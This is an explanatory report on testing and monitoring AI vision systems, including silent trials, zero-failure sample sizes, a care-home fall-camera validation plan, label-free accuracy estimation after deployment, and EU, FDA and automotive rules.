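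*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial that exposed a serious failure before release. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. It flagged every kidney as blocked, so its sensitivity rose to 100% and its specificity fell to zero.

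The new patients were younger, and more of their blockages were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the processed images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model with data from the trial and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. A degradation test that saved the original test images in another format would have taken little time and might have revealed the problem much earlier.

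The trial should use the same equipment as the final system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that slow systems in clinics delayed advice from a text-based AI tool, a problem that testing before deployment had not revealed.

Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. The review also found huge variation in how people run these evaluations and no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Prospective testing of any kind is uncommon. Only 2.5% of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States had links to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

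### How many clean cases are enough?

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails on a share p of all cases, it gets through n independent cases without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

A model that passes 300 test cases without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Engineers call this zero-failure testing, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to models with two classes.

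When a model misses none of n independent cases in a small sample, the exact 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Kwong and colleagues report that their final model had 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But only 6 of the 75 blocked kidneys in the second trial were from girls. With no misses in six independent cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

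The table shows how many cases are needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each failure increases that number.

| Failures in the test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The requirement can be looser for less serious failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that testers need 45 runs if none fails, and 77 if one does, to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

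Developers have to choose the number of cases in advance, since stopping when the results look good makes the bound invalid. They should also design the test so that a system can pass with some failures. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 cases meets the 1-in-1,000 requirement, but it would complete 3,000 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. If developers fix a fault that the test exposed, they need new cases to test the repaired system.

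The same rule applies to time. If a detector raises no false alarms in t hours, the 95% upper bound is 3/t alarms per hour. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* tested body-worn sensors on five young adults for 28.6 hours. The system raised no false alarms, which the study reports as 100% specificity, but the true rate could have been as high as one every 9.5 hours. With nine care-home residents, the system raised ten false alarms in 214 hours, or one every 21 hours. The young adults' result is therefore consistent with the residents' false alarm rate.

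The bound also applies only to data like the test data. One of Schneider and colleagues' models made no fall-detection errors on held-out clips from the staged dataset it was trained on, but it detected only 57% of the falls in the accident clips.

### Many clips from a few people

Clips of the same person are not independent, because someone who moves unusually in one clip will probably do so in the next. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

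design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1),

where m is the number of clips per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. If ρ is 0, clips of one person are no more alike than clips of different people. If it is 1, every clip of a person gives the same result. Dividing the number of clips by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent clips that would carry the same information.

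The cross-subject test of NTU RGB+D 120 uses 53 people. If they performed half of the dataset's clips, that would be about 57,000 clips, or 1,075 each. With an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is about 55, so the 57,000 clips carry the information of about 1,000 independent ones. The result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation within a person | Effective number of clips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57,000 |
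| 0.01 | 4,900 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 260 |
| 1 | 53 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* says that most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20 in practice, but video models may differ. Developers can estimate ρ from their own results by measuring how much accuracy varies between people.

Recording more clips of the same people soon stops helping. With a ρ of 0.05, clips of 53 people provide at most as much information as 53/0.05 = 1,060 independent clips, however many there are. Doubling the number of people would double that limit.

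For a model with 90% accuracy, the margin of error is 0.25 percentage points with 57,000 independent clips and about 1.8 points with an effective sample of 1,000. Comparisons between two models can be more precise because both are tested on the same people. Even so, a lead of a few tenths of a point might not hold for a different 53 people.

Repeated tests in the same room, with the same camera or at the same hospital are not independent, so a thousand nights without an error in one bedroom are much weaker evidence that a system is safe to deploy than ten such nights in each of a hundred bedrooms.

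### Objections to field testing

Field data take a long time to collect, especially on rare events. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* recorded 37 falls in 2,070 days, or one every 56 days. But a developer can measure false alarms without waiting for falls, because every ordinary hour provides data. The study also revealed problems that a laboratory test could easily miss. The phone failed to detect ten of the falls, and in six of those it never registered a strong enough impact, at least once because the person was not carrying it.

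Privacy is a harder problem. Schneider and colleagues call it ethically impractical to record real falls by elderly people, but Bayen and colleagues did so in six Californian homes for people with dementia. Relatives or other legal representatives had to consent, and residents could refuse at any time. The cameras recorded no sound and were not placed in bathrooms. Only 66 of the 193 residents took part, so the results may not hold for the rest.

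Field data also go out of date as cameras, software and residents change. If developers are allowed to keep the footage, they can run each new version on it, but they still need some recent recordings. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing data in trials as well, by counting an earlier patient's outcome towards the test of a new model if the old and new models agree on that patient. This works only if the patient would have received comparable care in the new trial.

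A public test set of real events can become another curated benchmark as developers tune their models to it. OmniFall's accident clips are already selected, since Schneider and colleagues chose videos with a clearly visible fall. Because every clip contains a fall, developers cannot use the set to measure how many false alarms a detector would raise on an ordinary day. Public sets are still useful for comparing methods, but to decide whether to deploy, developers need private data from the intended setting that they have not used for tuning.

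Synthetic data may lack the features that make real events hard to detect. The program that generated OmniFall's synthetic videos tended to show people smiling as they fell, until Schneider and colleagues asked for startled or panicked expressions. Such videos are better for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a detector misses a synthetic fall from a wheelchair, developers know what to check in real footage, but a successful detection is only weak evidence that the detector would catch a real fall.

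### A plan for a fall camera in a care home

The most useful precedent is *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese study that tested a ceiling-mounted depth camera in a home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. One co-author works for the company that runs the home. Two researchers watched all 6,272 hours of usable video without knowing what the system or the staff had reported, and found 74 falls. The system had detected 39 of them and the staff had reported 21.

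Staff reports would have been a poor standard for judging the camera. At least 18 of its 39 correct alerts were for falls that staff had not reported, so a test based on those reports would have counted these alerts as false alarms.

In the first four residents' recordings, the system had trouble detecting people in infrared images and locating their joints. Kamo and colleagues updated the software and tested it on the other three residents. It detected 23 of their 34 falls, compared with 16 of 40 before the update, although differences between the residents may explain part of the improvement. Over the whole study, more than half of the alerts were false, or about one false alarm per room every five or six days. At that rate, a home with 30 rooms would have about five false alarms a day.

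Suppose a care company wants a system that detects at least 80% of bedroom falls within a minute and raises no more than one false alarm per room every ten days. The camera in the Japanese study would have missed both targets. The following plan uses illustrative numbers, and its order lets the company stop early if the system does badly.

1. **Define the conditions and the event.** The system is for residents over 65 in single bedrooms, by day and night, including people with wheelchairs and walking frames. Bathrooms have no cameras, so falls there are outside the claim. The company also has to decide whether a slow, deliberate descent to the floor counts as a fall. Bayen and colleagues put 93 of their 272 classified falls in this category.
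2. **Use existing data.** The developer tests the model on people, rooms and cameras absent from its training data, then on a second dataset with separate classes for "fallen" and "lying". It also tests darkness, blankets, furniture that hides part of the body, and missing frames.
3. **Test the real camera in vacant bedrooms.** Volunteers stage falls from beds and wheelchairs and stay on the floor for several minutes. They also kneel, lie down and pick things up. The camera then watches 30 empty rooms for ten days. If there are no alarms in those 300 room-days, the rate in empty rooms is probably below one per 100 room-days.
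4. **Run a silent trial.** The system runs in 200 bedrooms across several homes for six months, with the model and threshold fixed.

The first two weeks of the silent trial cover 2,800 room-days, and the target for that period is at most 280 false alarms. If the system raises 500, the company can end the trial without waiting for more falls.

Measuring sensitivity takes longer. *Robots in Nursing Homes* reports that residents fall about 1.7 times a year and that 66% to 75% of falls happen in their rooms. At those rates, 200 residents would have about 120 falls in their rooms in six months. If residents who fall do so three times on average, and detection results for the same resident's falls have a correlation of 0.20, the design effect is 1.4 and the 120 falls provide about as much information as 86 independent falls. The system would then have to detect about 88% of the falls to show with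 95% confidence that its true sensitivity is at least 80%.

The video from 200 rooms would run to more than 800,000 hours, too much for anyone to watch in full. Reviewers could instead check every alert, every fall reported by staff, and every clip in which a simple, deliberately oversensitive program detects someone near the floor. They should also watch some complete days, chosen at random, with extra days for residents who fall often. Any falls that all these checks miss will make the measured sensitivity too high, so the company should separately report the sensitivity for the fully reviewed days.

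The report should give sensitivity and false alarms separately for day and night, for each home, and for wheelchair users. It should also give sensitivity averaged over residents, because one person who falls often can dominate the total. One resident in the Californian study fell 49 times in ten months.

A silent trial of a fall detector raises an ethical problem, because the system may detect someone on the floor while nobody comes to help. In the first two months of the Californian study, before staff regularly saw the videos, 8 of 26 residents who fell spent more than an hour on the ground. The trial therefore needs someone outside the care team to check the video and call the staff when a person seems to have been on the floor for several minutes. By then, the trial has already recorded the system's response within the first minute, so the call does not affect the sensitivity result.

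If the system meets both targets, a few homes can switch on live alerts. The outcome to measure is how quickly residents get help, since *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* found no convincing evidence that detection systems reduce the number of falls. In the Californian study, which involved researchers from the company that makes the system, average time on the ground dropped from 43 minutes to 14 once staff received live alerts. But it had already dropped to 23 minutes when staff only reviewed videos once a week, so the alerts may not explain the whole improvement. Switching on alerts in randomly chosen homes first, while the others continue with the silent system, would give a fairer estimate of the alerts' effect.

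## How is performance checked after deployment, and what do the rules require?

Once a care home switches on live alerts, reviewers stop watching whole days of video, so the company gets far fewer correct labels than it did during the trial. Operators of most deployed vision systems similarly have plenty of images but few correct labels to check the output against. They can try to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled images or pay people to label some of them.

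### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model's average confidence usually overestimates its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that instead counts how many answers exceed a threshold:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it was not trained on, and measure its accuracy.
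2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of these images above it equals the accuracy.
3. Run the model on unlabelled images from deployment. The share above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model labels eight of ten test images correctly. A threshold of 0.70 leaves eight of its confidence scores above it.

| Images | Confidence scores | Average | Above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
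| Labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.51 | 0.83 | 8 of 10 |
| Deployment | 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40 | 0.70 | 5 of 10 |

The method estimates 50% accuracy in deployment, while averaging the model's confidence would give 70%. Some of the eight labelled images above the threshold can be ones the model got wrong, as long as the same number of right answers fall below it. The method assumes that this balance also holds in deployment, so its estimate is too high if confident mistakes become more common.

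On newly collected versions of ImageNet, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The method did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subtypes. For example, a fall detector might encounter someone sliding out of a wheelchair when its training data included no such falls. On four datasets with this kind of change, the method's average errors were 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 22 to 30 for average confidence.

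### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Miller and colleagues found that plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data often gives a line. Finding that line required labels for the new data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate it without those labels. They measured how often each pair of neural networks gave the same answer on familiar images and on new ones. When the accuracies followed a line, these agreement rates followed nearly the same line.

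An operator can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates on the probit scale and use it to convert each model's known accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data. A refined version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new images.

The table shows the average error of the refined version and of the confidence threshold, in percentage points. R² measures how closely the agreement rates follow a line.

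| New data | R² | Error, agreement | Error, confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The method's main advantage is that R² can be calculated without labels, so an operator can see that the estimates for the last two datasets are less reliable. The method needs at least three models, but they can be copies of one network saved at different points in its training. It does not work for most classifiers other than neural networks, because their agreement and accuracy follow different lines. Baek and colleagues found the pattern by experiment and could not explain why neural networks show it, so a high R² suggests that the estimates are accurate but does not guarantee it.

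### How reliable the estimates are

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between the models' estimated scores and their true accuracies. A value of 1 means a method ranks the models in exactly the right order, and a negative value means it tends to reverse the order. The last column counts the methods with a correlation above 0.7.

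| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images with artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 of 10 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 of 10 |
| Satellite images | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 of 10 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 of 10 |
| Tissue from another hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 of 10 |
| Water birds on land | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 of 10 |
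| Chest X-rays, worst patient group | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 of 10 |

The methods work best on artificially damaged images, which researchers had mostly used to test them, and worst where models rely on shortcuts. If nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women, a model may confidently label a blond man as not blond. Other models that learned the same shortcut will agree with it, so neither confidence nor agreement reveals the mistake. When Yu and colleagues tested groups of images that were not tied to a shortcut, the failure disappeared.

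A high correlation does not show that the estimates are accurate. A method that overestimated every model's performance by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1. A high correlation is enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether the best one is safe to keep running.

Most of these methods estimate only accuracy, and when falls are rare, a fall detector can miss most of them and still have high accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that also estimates measures such as sensitivity. MOVAL adjusts the confidence scores separately for each class and averages several estimates. The researchers tested it on two sets of small images with artificial damage and on skin lesion photographs from seven outside collections.

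MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its sensitivity estimates were off by 15.8 points, compared with 19.4, so a detector with an estimated sensitivity of 80% could easily have a true sensitivity of 64%. It was least accurate for the share of positive predictions that are correct, with an average error of 24.1 points. The researchers also chose a different combination of estimates for each task, so a user with a new task may get worse results.

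MOVAL is mainly for changes of scanner, site or recording method. It assumes that the labels keep their meaning and the patients are similar, and it works best if the class frequencies are also similar. Li and colleagues recommend checking by hand or labelling more images if the estimate falls below the acceptable level, the confidence scores disagree strongly, or the estimated class frequencies have changed a lot.

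### Why no label-free method always works

Suppose 100 of 1,000 garden-camera pictures show only a cat's tail, and the model classifies those 100 as "cat". It gets 900 of the 1,000 pictures right if a tail counts as a cat, but only 800 if the tail pictures count as empty. The pictures, answers and confidence scores are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates accuracy without ground-truth labels must give the same estimate, which can be correct in at most one case.

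The problem remains even if everyone agrees on what the labels mean. Suppose a fall detector raises an alarm whenever a person is low in the picture. In the labelled data, half the clips show falls, and the person is low in 90% of the falls and 30% of the other clips. The detector is therefore 80% accurate. In deployment, the person is low in only 36% of clips, which has at least two possible explanations:

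| Explanation | Share of clips with a fall | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are low less often, but a low person is as likely as before to have fallen | 35% | 83% | 75% |
| Falls are rarer, but falls and other clips look the same as before | 10% | 72% | 25% |

Unlabelled clips cannot show which explanation is right. Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the model, accuracy on new data can be determined only if the relationship between the new images and their labels can also be determined. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods assume this relationship has not changed. Operators usually have to label some deployment data to check this assumption.

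### Labelling a random sample

A random sample of 400 images is enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 points. Rare events need a different sampling design, because if one clip in 10,000 shows a fall, 400 random clips will probably contain none.

Suppose a fall detector processes a million clips and raises 500 alarms. Reviewers check every alarm and find 80 real falls. They also check 10,000 random clips from the rest and find one fall, which suggests about 100 missed falls overall and a sensitivity of 44%. But with only one missed fall in the sample, the true sensitivity could be from about 13% to 97%. Reviewers can narrow this range by checking more of the clips in which someone is near the floor, if they correct for sampling those clips more often.

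An operator who counted only reported errors would know about the 420 false alarms but perhaps none of the missed falls, so the detector would seem to catch every fall.

Comparing two independent records can help estimate how many events both missed. If a camera detects 40 falls, staff report 30, and 20 falls appear in both records, the camera caught two-thirds of the falls that staff knew about. If it caught the same share of all falls, there were about 60 in total, 10 of which nobody recorded. But the camera and staff may both miss a quiet fall behind a bed, which makes the estimate too low. The comparison also stops working once alerts go live, because staff then learn of many falls from the camera.

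Labels from another model can make a small human sample more informative. In a method tested by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a second model labels the unchecked images, and the human labels correct its mistakes:

estimated error = error according to the second model on unchecked images + (true error − error according to the second model, both on checked images).

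If the second model's labels give an error rate of 12% on the unchecked images and 13% on the checked ones, but the true rate on the checked images is 18%, the corrected estimate is 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a better model makes it more precise.

Zhang and colleagues added gradually increasing noise to small images, with one human label for every 15 unlabelled images. The true average error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the human labels raised it at about step 800. A monitor that used no human labels never raised an alarm.

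All three monitors tracked the average error since monitoring began, an average that can rise slowly after a sudden failure. If a model has a 5% error rate for 900 days and then a 25% error rate, the average takes another 300 days to reach 10%. An operator who needs a faster warning should also track the error rate over recent weeks.

### Drift alarms, incident reports and rollback

A drift alarm compares incoming images with earlier ones and warns when they look different. It can run continuously without labels, but it doesn't measure whether accuracy has dropped. A newly painted wall may set it off without affecting accuracy, and it misses a change in what counts as a fall because the images stay the same. Changed images are also hard to tell from ordinary ones. The method in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* distinguished normal driving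 images from ones taken in bad conditions with an AUROC of only 0.83.

Simple checks can catch some failures earlier. An alarm for new file formats would have flagged the change that broke the kidney ultrasound model in its silent trial. Operators can also track how many images the system rejects, how long it takes and how many alerts it raises. A sudden drop in alerts deserves as much attention as a sudden rise, because the system may have stopped detecting events.

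Incident reports can reveal dangerous failures that nobody thought to test for, but they do not give an error rate. Lin and colleagues discuss two American sources on automated driving. California's reports record when automated driving was interrupted during road tests, but companies test on different roads and in different conditions. The federal crash reports can be incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and they don't include the miles driven. Companies also differ in how much they find out about crashes, so one whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a less safe competitor.

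Operators should decide before launch which results will make them stop the system and who has the authority to stop it. If an update caused the problem, they can return to an earlier version. They also need to restore any software that prepares the model's input, such as a pose estimation program. Returning to an earlier version may not help if the problem came from a new camera or a different group of residents. A care home would then have to go back to regular checks by staff.

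### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. It sets no minimum score, but makers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Other articles require makers to use data that suit the intended setting, to have a system for collecting performance data after sale, and to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

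A maker would not meet these duties by reporting a benchmark score alone. The score could be included in the instructions, but it would not show that the system suits the people and places it is meant for, or that it still works a year after deployment.

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include searching for people by their faces.

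AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Until then, makers do not have a full set of tests to follow. The Act's original 2024 text counts medical devices among these products but leaves cars largely to separate vehicle laws.

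### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for a stated use. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective for that use, or as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. A score on a public benchmark would not normally be enough, but for many devices a test on stored images from suitable patients can be.

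The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices encourages makers to plan how they will monitor performance in use, since changes in patients or equipment can reduce it. Such guidance is not legally binding. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates in advance, including how they will test each one. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use, but set no new requirements.

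Makers must already by law report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. These reports depend on someone noticing the problem and connecting it with the device. If software misses a tumour that doctors find two years later, perhaps nobody will check the software's output for the original scan.

### Standards for road vehicles

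ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when no part of the vehicle is broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the model fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep looking for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road.

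ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the data used to train and test it, and monitoring during operation. Developers have to combine the evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

A benchmark score could be part of the evidence under either standard, but it would not be enough, because it covers only the situations in its test set and doesn't measure how the rest of the vehicle responds.
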